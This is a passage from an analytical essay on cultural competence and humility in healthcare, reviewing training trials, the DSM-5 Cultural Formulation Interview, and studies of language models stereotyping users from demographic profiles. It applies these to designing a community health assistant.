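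The nurse had learned a trait list like the one Pearson printed, and used a generalisation from it to discount the patient's moaning. Even if the generalisation had been true on average, the moaning was better evidence about this patient.

Tervalon and Murray-García proposed cultural humility as a better aim for training. Doctors who practice it commit to examining their own assumptions throughout their careers, reducing the imbalance of power between themselves and patients, and working with communities as partners. In the consultation, the doctor becomes the patient's student, and the patient says how much culture has to do with the problem. Their article describes a man who is a Mexican American, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. Only he can explain how these roles combine and which of them bear on his illness.

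The critics of cultural competence training still want doctors to learn about groups. "Coining", a Southeast Asian healing practice, leaves lines on the skin, and a doctor who has never heard of it may mistake a Cambodian child's marks for abuse. But the critics doubt that ignorance explains most unequal care. In one emergency department, Latino patients with broken long bones were half as likely as white patients to receive painkillers, yet a follow-up study found that the doctors there judged the two groups' pain to be the same. Teaching the doctors more about Latino patients would probably not have closed that gap.

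Their article is an editorial and does not test whether humility improves care. Some of it has no equivalent in a model, which has no career to reflect on, so the developer has to do the self-examination, for example by searching conversation logs for places where the assistant assumed something the user had not said. The assistant can still follow the rule the nurse broke, which is to give what a person says more weight than what is usual in her group.

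### Interviews about culture

Kleinman and Benson's interview gives clinicians a way to learn from the patient. It has six steps, most of which the association could adapt.

| Step | What the clinician does | What the association could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic identity | Asks about the patient's identity and whether it matters to her | Have the assistant leave this out unless the user raises it or the answer depends on it |
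| What is at stake | Finds out what the illness threatens, such as relationships, money, faith or life | Have it ask the daughter what worries her most about telling her mother |
| Illness narrative | Asks "What do you call this problem?" and "What do you most fear about the treatment?" | Have it use the family's own word for the illness |
| Stresses and supports | Asks about family tensions, work and money | Have it ask who else is helping, if that would change the advice |
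| The clinician's own culture | Considers how medical habits and biases affect the care | Have members and the developer review logs for assumptions |
| Effects of the approach | Considers whether attention to culture is helping or doing harm | Let users skip questions, and count how often they do |

Kleinman and Benson warn that patients may find questions about cultural difference intrusive and feel singled out. They have also seen clinicians treat the answers like a blood test result and use them to end the conversation. For clinicians with little time, they reduce the interview to asking patients what matters most to them in their illness and treatment. A clinician can ask anybody this question without guessing at their background.

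Psychiatrists have a standard version, the Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013 with DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. It has 16 questions and takes about 20 minutes, according to Schouler-Ocak and colleagues. The questions cover how the patient defines the problem, what she thinks caused it, who supports her, how she has coped and sought help, and what help she wants. One is about whether anything has kept her from getting help, such as cost, time off work, family responsibilities or stigma. Asking that question could have revealed the bus driver's late shifts in the case of the missed HIV appointments.

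*Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug, 2026) reports that the interview's international field trial involved 75 clinicians, 318 patients and 86 relatives in six countries. Patients and clinicians found a 14-question pilot version feasible, acceptable and useful, though clinicians rated it lower than patients did. These opinions do not show that anyone received better treatment.

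*Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice from implementing the DSM-5 cultural formulation* (Wallin, Galanti and colleagues, 2022) reports a Swedish trial that compared diagnoses in 134 new outpatients who had the interview and 122 who had only the usual assessment. Clinicians diagnosed depression in 33.6 per cent of the interview group and 27.9 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among patients whose first language was not Swedish, the gap was wider (42.1 against 26.1 per cent) but still not statistically significant. The interview also did not reduce the proportion of patients without a definite diagnosis (26.9 against 23.8 per cent).

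Svamo and colleagues cite this trial as showing that the interview helps to identify depression in non-native speakers, which is more than the figures support. Only 256 of the 801 eligible patients whom the clinic had randomly assigned ended up in the consented sample. A higher rate of diagnosis also helps patients only if the extra diagnoses are correct, which the trial did not test.

Svamo and colleagues describe a more encouraging American randomised trial with Spanish-speaking families of children aged two to seven. Families who had the interview had better attendance, felt better understood and had better treatment outcomes than those who had a standard assessment. *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance* is the protocol for another randomised trial, of the interview's effect on the relationship between patient and clinician. It allows about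 an hour for a session that uses the interview, three times the usual estimate for the questions alone.

Many clinicians who could use the interview do not. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) found that staff at a large Dutch mental health organisation used the questions in only 13.2 per cent of intakes, even though the organisation had built them into its intake form and offered an online course. Lack of time is one reason. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026), which combined ten papers on the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries, found a less obvious one. When patients talked about family duties, money and relationships, many clinicians did not recognise this as cultural information, and those who did were often unsure how to use it in treatment.

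Questions about identity caused the most trouble. Patients often did not understand them, and clinicians had to explain them in their own words. In Denmark, where "culture" can stand in for race, clinicians were embarrassed to ask and feared making patients feel like outsiders. Swedish clinicians were more comfortable because they could ask everyone the same questions, immigrant or not. An assistant can easily follow the Swedish practice and ask all users the same questions. Asking only those with foreign-sounding names how much their relatives want to know would already be stereotyping them.

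Asking also raises expectations. Svamo and colleagues tried the interview with six Norwegian inpatients aged 14 to 17. The adolescents liked it and expected staff to share what they said and use it to plan their treatment. If the association's assistant asks the daughter three questions and then gives her the leaflet everyone gets, it wastes her time and gives her a reason not to answer again.

### Avoiding the subject

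Clinicians who worry about stereotyping may stop asking about culture. Watt, Abbott and Reath (2015), in *Cultural competency training of GP Registrars*, interviewed 14 experienced general practitioners who supervised trainees in Western Sydney, where up to half of the residents in some areas were born overseas. Nine of the 14 thought they did not need much background knowledge of a patient's culture. They preferred to treat everyone with respect, respond to what each patient said, and explore culture only when it seemed relevant. They saw adjusting their approach to a patient's background as stereotyping.

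A doctor who takes this approach never asks the question that humility requires, even though the approach sounds humble. Some of the supervisors left it to Aboriginal patients to identify themselves. When accreditation rules required these supervisors to ask, they were surprised by how many Aboriginal patients they had. Others waited for a sign of trouble, such as a patient who kept returning with the same complaint or did not follow advice. Watt and colleagues point out that a patient who feels misunderstood may go elsewhere, in which case the doctor never sees the sign. Many patients also leave a consultation without raising everything they came to discuss.

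The remaining supervisors used what they knew about groups to prepare. One referred patients with diabetes to dietitians who spoke their language. Another had learned that some patients found a frank discussion of side effects so alarming that they might not take the medicine. These doctors also said they worried about stereotyping. Knowing about a group helped them decide what to have ready and what to handle carefully, and they could still adjust once the patient spoke.

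Watt and colleagues heard from volunteers who may have been unusually interested in the subject, and they did not observe any consultations. But other clinicians have described the same avoidance. Some of those in Deshmukh and colleagues' review did not ask about culture, family support, guilt or shame because they were afraid of seeming to stigmatise patients, and a psychiatrist who avoids all four subjects will miss much of what troubles people.

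### What a model does with a profile

Language models can make both mistakes, depending on what the developer gives them. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied demographic conditioning by comparing seven models' answers to 55 questions with those of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents.

Each model answered under three conditions. In the first, it received no information about the person and answered from its own general perspective. In the second, it received a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments instead of the profile. The accuracy score is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. A perfect score is 1.

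Zhong and colleagues also measured homogenisation, the loss of differences between members of a group. Their formula is

H = (1/N) Σ 1[ ‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖ ].

For each of the N people, m is the model's list of answers, h is the person's own list, and c is the centre of the person's group, which is the list of the group's median answers to each question. The double bars are the distance between two lists. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model's answers are nearer the centre than the person's own, and 0 otherwise. H is therefore the share of people for whom the model's answers are more typical of their group than their own answers are. Zhong and colleagues calculated H for each of the six labels and averaged the results.

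The baseline replaces the model's answers with those of another random member of the community. This gives about 50 per cent, because either of two random people is equally likely to be nearer the centre.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: dialogue (careers / investments) | Nearer the centre: profile | Nearer the centre: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
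| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. GPT-5.1, the most capable of them, improved only from 0.584 to 0.613, and placed 80.8 per cent of people nearer their group's centre than they really were. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles raise accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes.

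### When the average is the best guess

Much of this movement toward the centre is what an accurate predictor would produce. Suppose a model knows only which group a person belongs to. The group's average answer to a question is μ, and individual answers vary around it with variance σ². If the model guesses a, its expected squared error is

E[(h − a)²] = σ² + (a − μ)²,

which is smallest when a = μ. The best guess for every member is the group average, so a perfect predictor with nothing but a label would put nearly everybody closer to the centre than they are and score close to 100 per cent on H. A model that matched the 50 per cent baseline by imitating a random member would have an expected squared error of 2σ², twice as large.

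The argument does not fit the study exactly, because Zhong and colleagues used medians and correlations, and a profile combines six labels. But it still implies that a rate of 80.8 per cent is not in itself a fault.

Other results in the paper are better evidence of stereotyping. Accurate predictions from labels should reproduce the differences between groups at about their real size. Four of the models exaggerated these differences by 40 to 77 per cent, though GPT-5.1 did not exaggerate them. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when it received a profile but still placed 69.4 per cent of people nearer the centre of their group, so the shift toward the group did not depend on a gain in accuracy.

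The dialogue results are weaker evidence of a remedy than they seem, because GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group without moving toward the person. The share of people it placed nearer the centre of their group than they were fell to 32.4 per cent, so it made about two thirds seem less typical than they were. Its accuracy also fell, to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, both below the 0.584 it scored with no information at all. This is probably because the conversations were artificial. GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile, so the personal details were invented and could not reveal what the real respondent believed.

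Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, the collection of conversations about values. Three of the four models again moved away from the group centres. This check measured only distance from the centre, so a lower homogenisation rate does not show that the answers suited the people better. Real conversation may well help, though, since people reveal things about themselves.

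The length of the conversation mattered too. In a separate test with 200 people, GPT-5.1 placed 81.3 per cent of them nearer the centre when given a profile, 85.1 per cent after one turn of conversation and 80.5 per cent after three. The figure dropped to 23.6 per cent only after five turns. DeepSeek-V3's figure changed gradually, and Qwen2.5-72B's hardly changed. Someone who asks the association's assistant a single question may therefore get an answer that depends on her group as much as if she had filled in a form.

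A guess from the group average becomes harmful when the assistant treats it as knowledge of the person. The nurse did this when she held on to what she had learned about Hispanic patients while one of them lay moaning. If x is what a person's words suggest about her view, and those words are an imperfect guide with error variance e², the best estimate under the usual bell-curve assumptions is

estimate = μ + w(x − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + e²).

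Suppose members average 6 on a ten-point scale of how much say a family should have, and one member's message suggests a score of 2. If her message is vague, so that e² equals σ², then w is 0.5 and the best estimate is 4. If she states her view clearly, so that e² is only a ninth of σ², then w is 0.9 and the best estimate is 2.4. The clearer she is, the less the group average should count, but the nurse in effect set w to zero and relied on the average alone.

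### What a model does with hints

People rarely send a chatbot a list of labels or state their values that clearly. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect what users reveal in passing. They created 60 simulated people, or personas, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each persona asked 52 questions taken from real health forums.

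The design allows members of a culture to differ. Varadarajan and colleagues drew each culture's values and norms from Mosaica, a database that specialists compiled with the communities. Each persona accepted or rejected each value at random. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions rested on two values, respect for authority and politeness. A persona who accepted both values followed the norm, one who rejected both avoided it, and one who accepted only one was neutral.

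The personas had 18 earlier conversations with an AI assistant, three of them about health. They showed their norms through their manners and choices and never named their culture, though they could use a greeting such as "Namaste". A checklist contained recommendations for how a good answer should allow for each norm a persona followed or avoided. The table shows the share of these recommendations that GPT-5.2 met.

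| What GPT-5.2 received | Norms the persona followed | Norms the persona avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and the earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to reason about cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.2's apparent skill at recognising personas who had rejected a norm came mostly from its default answers. It met 47.3 per cent of the recommendations for these personas before it had seen any conversation, and the conversations added only 4.4 percentage points. An answer that never mentions elders will often suit someone who does not defer to them. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to a Western default in the models, which happens to suit people who have moved away from their culture's norms.

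The low figures for followed norms are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 met only 22.2 per cent of the recommendations even when it was given the persona's norms, so missed hints cannot fully explain the low figures. Some of the recommendations may go beyond what a sensible answer would contain. A good doctor answering a question about a rash will not also discuss how the patient's family makes decisions, how she greets people and what she eats.

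GPT-5.2 also wrote the test conversations and checklists, judged which questions were relevant, and graded the answers, including its own. When two people checked 50 answers, GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent, while the two people agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the percentage scores, because the same grader applied the same checklists in every condition.

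CCBench and Zhong and colleagues' study seem to disagree, since one finds that models rely heavily on group membership and the other finds that they ignore it. The difference probably comes from what the models were given. Labels in a profile pulled their predictions toward the group, while hints in a conversation barely changed their health advice. An assistant could therefore make both mistakes with the same user, guessing her views from her age and origin and overlooking what she said two messages earlier.

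### Asking, inferring or offering options

The association can have its assistant ask the daughter what she needs to know, infer it from what she has written, or set out several options and let her choose.

| Approach | Cost to the user | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Another message, and perhaps a private disclosure | She finds the question intrusive or gives up | Her answer would change the advice, and a wrong guess would hurt |
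| Inferring | None that she can see | She cannot correct a guess she does not know about | The guess is usually right and easy to reverse |
| Offering options | More to read, and a choice to make | Weak readers get lost, or everyone takes the first option | There are a few reasonable courses, and she may not want to explain herself |

A simple rule shows when a question is worth asking. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs her c, then asking is better when

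(1 − p) × L > c.

This assumes that her answer settles the matter. A member who writes in one of the association's two languages probably wants a reply in the same language. If this guess is right 95 per cent of the time and she can correct it with a word, asking would cause more trouble than it saves. But the most common view among members about breaking bad news is right for only half of them, and a mistake could damage a family, so almost any question is better than guessing.

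Knowledge about the group improves this calculation but doesn't determine the answer. The developer knows from the association's survey that members agree on most things but are split on bad news, so the assistant can save its questions for that subject. The better-prepared supervisors in Sydney did something similar.

An assistant should ask about whatever would change its advice. If it needs to know whether someone can take a gelatine capsule, it should ask whether she avoids eating anything. Asking her religion would be more intrusive and less useful, since many people follow only some of their religion's rules. Asking about food also avoids the abstract questions about identity that psychiatric patients found confusing.

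The trials of the Cultural Formulation Interview only indirectly support having a chatbot ask members about their circumstances, because they tested a conversation with a trained clinician. A chatbot's typed question is quicker to answer and much easier to abandon. The young adults in Jeon and colleagues' study wanted ChatGPT to ask about their circumstances, but they had come to a two-day workshop to improve it. A member with a slow connection and a frightened mother in the next room may have less patience for questions.

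Inference is fast, and every assistant has to do some of it. Its errors fall mainly on people who differ from the majority of their group, and they can't see from the response why the advice doesn't fit. Varadarajan and colleagues cite studies in which a user's name led models to assume a majority culture, and in which models relied on stereotypes even after users had stated their own characteristics. The assistant can reduce the harm by stating its guess. The daughter can read "I've assumed that you'll be the one talking to her" in a second and correct it if it's wrong.

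Including all three options in the reply, which is Overton pluralism, lets a member use the association's knowledge without saying anything about herself. A user who would never volunteer that her family expects to decide will find her situation in the reply, which solves the problem of patients who do not identify themselves unless asked. If everyone who asks sees the same options, nobody is singled out. However, the reply is about three times as long, at a time when the reader may be upset, and the order of the options may influence her.

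One reply can combine the three approaches. The assistant could begin with what is true for everyone, such as the mother's right to ask her docters about her own results. It could then describe each of the three courses in a sentence and ask what worries the daughter most about telling her mother. The reply is useful even if she ignores the question. If she answers that her mother will give up hope, the assistant can suggest ways to find out how much her mother wants to hear. If she says that her brothers disagree with her, she needs help talking to them instead. She does not have to state her origin in either case. The assistant still does not know what the mother wants, because only the mother can say.

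The developer also has to decide what the assistant remembers. In a preliminary test on GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues added short notes to the profile, drawn from the person's real survey answers, such as that the user "strongly values family". The share of people nearer their group's centre rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. They suspect that such notes act as further labels. The assistant should therefore keep the daughter's answer as she gave it, with the question and the date, and let her see and delete it. A note that she was "worried in March that her mother would lose hope" will still make sense to her in June, even if she thinks differently by then, whereas the label "traditional family" could affect every later answer she gets, including those unrelated to her mother.

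## Measuring whether people are better served

An assistant can ask the daughter sensible questions and remember her answers accurately, yet leave her no better off than an ordinary chatbot would. To find out whether the assistant helps, the association needs evidence about what happens to the people who use it. Healthcare researchers have had the same problem when evaluating training, and they have often settled for weaker evidence because asking doctors about a course is much cheaper than following their patients.

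The table orders the possible measures by how close they come to the people a service is for.

| Measure | In healthcare | For the association's assistant | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the work | Trainees rate the course | The board likes the demonstration | Whether anything has changed |
| Knowledge and attitudes | Trainees fill in a questionnaire | The model matches a survey or passes a benchmark | Whether behaviour differs in practice |
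| Behaviour | Patients or observers report what the doctor did | Reviewers check answers to real questions | Whether the behaviour helped anyone |
| Experience | Patients say whether they felt respected and understood | Users say the same | Whether their problem got better |
| Benefit | Blood pressure falls, or patients keep appointments | Users do what they came for help with | Whether some people lost out |
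| Harm | Patients miss care or suffer from stereotyping | Users act on bad advice, or relatives read a private question | Harms too rare to appear in one study |

Satisfaction, knowledge and attitudes are proxies for a benefit that nobody has observed yet. They are useful only if they rise and fall with that benefit, and in healthcare they often have not.

### Trials of training

*Development and evaluation of a cultural competency training curriculum* (Thom, Tirado and colleagues, 2006) followed 53 primary care doctors at four practices in northern California and 429 of their patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. At two randomly chosen practices, the doctors took a course of about four and a half hours on patients' beliefs, communication, and working with interpreters and families. Doctors at all four practices received a report on how their patients had rated them.

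On average, the doctors rated the course 4.3 out of 5 overall and 4.45 for improving their communication with patients. But six months later, their patients' results looked similar to those of other patients.

| Change over six months | Patients of trained doctors | Patients of other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the doctor's cultural competence (0–100) | +3.7 | +1.8 |
| Trust in the doctor (0–100) | −0.7 | −0.2 |
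| Satisfaction (0–100) | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Weight | −2.5 lb | −0.7 lb |
| Systolic blood pressure | +1.7 mmHg | +0.1 mmHg |
| Glycosylated haemoglobin (long-term blood sugar) | +0.02 points | +0.07 points |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The course was short, and the other doctors also had their patients' feedback to learn from, so a longer course might have done more. The trial also lost many of the people the course was meant to help. Only about a quarter of the eligible patients completed every questionnaire. Of the patients who did not respond, 40 per cent were Asian and 54 per cent did not have English as their main language, compared with 18 and 32 per cent of those who responded.

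*Cultural competence education for health professionals*, a 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, looked for controlled trials that compared training with no training. It found five, with 337 professionals and about 8,400 patients, at least 3,463 of them from minority backgrounds.

| Outcome | Result for training (95% confidence interval) | Patients |
|---|---|---|
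| Black patients with diabetes who reached their cholesterol target | 2 percentage points fewer (6 fewer to 2 more) | 2,699 |
| Weight loss | 0.07 standard deviations (−0.41 to 0.55) | 68* |
| Patients' rating of the doctor's cultural competence | 0.11 standard deviations (−0.63 to 0.85) | 68* |
| Mutual understanding between doctor and patient | 0.21 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.42) | 109 |
| Attendance at counselling | 1.53 times as likely (1.03 to 2.27) | 28* |

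\* After a correction for patients who share a doctor or clinic.

The review found no evidence that training improved treatment outcomes. The cholesterol trial was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely, but the trial with 68 patients was too small to rule out either a large benefit or considerable harm. Judging by its outcomes, the smaller trial appears to be Thom and colleagues', which had several hundred patients, counted as 68 because they came from only four practices.

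The gains in understanding and attendance are encouraging, but the evidence for them is weak. The confidence interval for mutual understanding begins at zero, and the attendance result is based on the equivalent of 28 women. Cochrane's summary for general readers describes those women as "three times more likely" to attend, but the figure in its results is 1.53. None of the five trials measured adverse outcomes, so they could not have detected whether the training made a doctor more inclined to stereotype.

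Later reviews have found more studies but not much more evidence about patients. *Health workforce cultural competency interventions* (Jongen, McCalman and Bainbridge, 2018) covered 16 evaluations from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Among health workers, nine evaluations reported better knowledge, seven better skills and five better attitudes. Six reported on the care patients received and two on patients' health, and these showed very limited signs of improvement. Only four of the 16 used an existing validated measure.

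The University of Leicester review by Beeston and colleagues found that 17 of 21 programmes reported short-term gains in staff knowledge, attitudes or self-reported behaviour. Only four had a comparison group, and only six followed staff beyond the end of the course. Among those six, staff retained some knowledge in some programmes and showed no lasting improvement in others.

Gains from training can shrink or even reverse. *Healthcare Professionals' Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care* (Nikitara, Mba and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which staff attitudes improved straight after a course but had fallen below their starting point by the follow-up. Among dietitians on another course, the share with good consultation skills rose from 60 to 80 per cent, but some of the gains had shrunk two months later.

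The same review includes one of the few hopeful results on health. After a pharmacist-led training programme, Asian patients' average glycosylated haemoglobin fell from 6.9 to 6.7 per cent, and from 8.0 to 7.65 per cent among those with poor control. These are before-and-after changes, however, and patients selected for high readings tend to have lower ones next time even if their care stays the same.

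### Why reviewers disagree

The European Psychiatric Association's 2026 guidance makes a much more confident claim. Schouler-Ocak and colleagues open it by calling cultural competence training "proven to improve quality of care, effectiveness, and patient satisfaction", but they warn that studies often measure competence by confidence or comfort.

This is partly because the reviews accepted different kinds of evidence. Cochrane included only controlled trials. Schouler-Ocak and colleagues summarised ten earlier reviews and five conceptual articles, and excluded evaluations of single training programmes. Their method was reasonable for gathering advice on what to teach, but it is poor for establishing whether the teaching works. Reviews of reviews also tend to count the same trials more than once. For example, Thom and colleagues' trial appears in both Jongen's review and the Leicester one.

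The choice of outcome matters even more. Beeston and colleagues list Thom and colleagues' trial both among the studies that reported improvement and among those that found no lasting gain. Both descriptions are fair, because the doctors said they had learned a great deal but the trial detected no benefit to their patients.

The term "cultural competence" also covers very different activities. Truong, Paradies and Priest (2014), in *Interventions to improve cultural competency in healthcare*, examined 19 reviews and found some improvement in patients' outcomes in seven of the nine that reported them. Four of those seven were about programmes for patients, such as diabetes classes in their own language, not courses for staff. A reader who treats all 19 as evidence on "cultural competence" could easily credit staff training with improvements that came from the programmes for patients.

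### Changing the service

The evidence is better for services that changed what they offered patients. Truong and colleagues describe a review of 11 randomised trials of diabetes education tailored to patients' language, beliefs and literacy. Patients knew more about diabetes and controlled their blood sugar better for up to a year, but none of the trials ran long enough to show whether patients had fewer complications. Other reviews found that bilingual health workers and "patient navigators", who help people find their way through the health system, were among the most successful interventions.

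Psychotherapists have tested cultural adaptation more than anyone else. Smith, Soto and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Adaptations and Therapist Multicultural Competence*, combined 99 studies and found an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 after allowing for journals' tendency to publish favourable results. At 0.35, the average client in adapted therapy does better than about 64 per cent of clients in the comparison groups.

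Some of that benefit may come from the therapy itself. Smith and Trimble (2016), in *Culturally Adapted Mental Health Services*, found that 47 per cent of the 79 studies in an earlier analysis had compared adapted therapy with no treatment, usually a waiting list. Ordinary therapy would probably have helped more than a waiting list too. They cite another meta-analysis that compared adapted therapy only with genuine alternative treatments and found a benefit of 0.32 standard deviations. This benefit is modest, but it is better evidence that the adaptation helped.

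It is harder to say which adaptation helped. According to Smith and Trimble, 76 per cent of the programmes included cultural content or values, 70 per cent used the clients' preferred language, and 60 per cent matched clients with therapists of a similar background. If a programme did all three, we cannot tell whether clients responded to the values or simply understood the therapist. Only 11 per cent asked clients what they wanted to achieve.

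Black men in the United States have high rates of uncontrolled blood pressure, and many see their barber more often than a doctor. *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants* describes how researchers randomly divided 52 Black-owned barbershops in Los Angeles into two groups. In one group, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist, who prescribed medicine in the shop. In the other, barbers handed out leaflets and encouraged customers to see a doctor.

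TCTMD's *Mixing Haircuts and Hypertension Rx a 'Home Run' for Blood Pressure Control* (2018) reports that after six months, average systolic pressure had fallen by 27 mmHg among the men who could see a pharmacist and by 9 mmHg among the others. After adjustment for other factors, the difference was 21.6 mmHg, and it lasted at least a year. The American College of Cardiology's *Blood Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (2018) adds that the men with pharmacists were taking an average of 2.6 blood pressure drugs, compared with 1.4 for the others, and that there were no serious adverse events.

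Both groups in this trial, which people often cite as a triumph of cultural tailoring, had the familiar shop and the trusted barber. They differed in whether effective treatment was available there. *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes* covers a barber programme with a similar result. Among men with high readings, the programme worked when barbers referred them to a hypertension specialist, but not when they referred them to a primary care doctor. The Los Angeles trial had no group that saw the same pharmacists somewhere else, so it cannot show how much the barbershop contributed.

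If an assistant explains high blood pressure in exactly the right words but then tells the user to see a doctor she cannot get an appointment with, it helps her little more than the leaflet did. The association might help more people by connecting the assistant to a clinic's booking system than by improving its tone.

### Clients' ratings and therapists' ratings

A service that cannot afford a trial of benefit still has to choose whether to ask clients or therapists for ratings. Smith and colleagues combined 15 studies of therapists' cultural competence and found that its correlation with treatment outcomes was 0.38 when clients rated the therapist and 0.06 when therapists rated themselves. Squaring these correlations shows that the clients' ratings were associated with about 14 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the therapists' with less than half of one per cent.

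A therapist's opinion of her own cultural competence is almost useless as a sign of whether her clients are improving. People can feel competent despite obvious difficulties. In a survey of 183 diabetes nurses described by Nikitara and colleagues, 88.5 per cent felt competent to care for diverse patients, although more than 60 per cent reported trouble with language and with communication.

Clients' ratings are better, but they may not measure cultural competence specifically. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) combined 18 studies in which clients did the rating. The ratings correlated 0.29 with improvement and 0.75 with how clients felt about the therapy in general, including their satisfaction and their relationship with the therapist. A client who likes her therapist probably gives high marks for everything, and one who is recovering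 may credit the therapist. Published studies found much stronger correlations than unpublished dissertations (0.67 against 0.28), so the true figures may be lower.

### Cultural safety

Irihapeti Ramsden, a Māori nurse, developed cultural safety in New Zealand around 1990. Truong and colleagues report that she originally defined a service as safe if its methods do not assault a person's identity by being alien to their culture. New Zealand's nursing authorities later applied the idea to differences of age, sex, class, religion and disability as well as ethnicity. Nurses have to examine their own culture and the power they hold, but they do not have to master the patient's customs. The patient decides whether the care was safe.

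Passing an examination on Māori customs does not show that a nurse's care is culturally safe, because the nurse may still speak to a Māori patient in a way that humiliates him. Curtis and colleagues, who reviewed cultural safety in 2019, want to hold organisations to the same standard and also judge them by progress towards equal health. The second test is important because patients cannot detect every failure in their care, and may feel respected by a doctor who has prescribed the wrong drug.

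A questionnaire can also miss the people a service has treated worst, since they may have stopped coming. Some studies that use the term "cultural safety" have lost its central idea. For example, staff attitudes fell below their starting point after one cultural safety course, but the study measured what the staff thought rather than what their patients thought.

In *The meanings of cultural competence in mental health*, Aggarwal, Cedeño and colleagues (2016) started from the possibility that patients and staff mean different things by good care. They held separate discussions with eight patients, nine clinicians and nine administrators from the psychiatry department of a hospital in Queens, New York, a borough where no ethnic group has a majority. Seven of the administrators defined cultural competence by the traits of groups, such as beliefs, religions and languages, while six of the clinicians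 and seven of the patients described care that fits the individual.

Patients and clinicians still disagreed about what such care involves. All the groups wanted clinicians to explain the options. Patients wanted explanations so that they could take part in the decision as equals, while clinicians and administrators mostly saw explanations as a way to educate patients and persuade them to accept treatment. Two patients and three administrators, but no clinicians, mentioned bias among clinicians as a problem.

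One patient of mixed background needed help with depression, but her therapist discussed her culture, her hair and her eyes at every session. "All she wanted to talk about was my culture," the patient complained. An administrator using a checklist of cultural topics could have given that therapist full marks.

These were single discussions at one hospital, and clinicians referred the patients, so the discussions may have left out patients with serious complaints. But the association could easily repeat the administrators' mistake. Its board might count how often the assistant mentions elders, festivals or traditional food, while a member with a sick mother wants to know which clinic is open on Saturday.

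### What cultural benchmarks establish

Many developers test cultural alignment by giving a model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people in a particular country. This is closest to a knowledge test for trainees, and it can fail to measure even knowledge accurately.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' value scores for different countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Suppose three countries' true scores for respect for authority are 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and a model gives all three a 50. The model appears perfectly aligned with the second country, even though its score reflects nothing specific to that country. The paper therefore also measures how far a model's answers for a country differ from the model's global average.

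Changing the format of a survey question can shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ from one another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the format without changing the meaning, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, real countries differed with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

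They found similar instability when models had to judge people instead of stating values. Each model compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Its preferences could shift when it had to give reasons before choosing, or when the instructions called it a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when the model had to take a side, but when they added the option of no preference, it chose that option every time. A tester can therefore change the result by adding or removing one option. The model's choice of no preference does not prove that it values everybody equally, since it may just have learned to avoid such comparisons.

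They also tested whether a match on a few values predicts a match on others. They sorted 65 countries into groups using all six of a standard set of cultural dimensions, then compared these with groups based on only one or two. The two sets of groups matched little better than chance. The same was true of data from real people, so the problem is not limited to the models. The association cannot test its assistant on family decisions and assume that it will also be right about modesty or religion.

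Finally, Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. Even with the better of two kinds of instruction, the models' answers were almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another, so a survey from the wrong country would have been a better guide. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the models because they had to pick one option per question, while a country's figure summarises many people and so tends to lie between the extremes.

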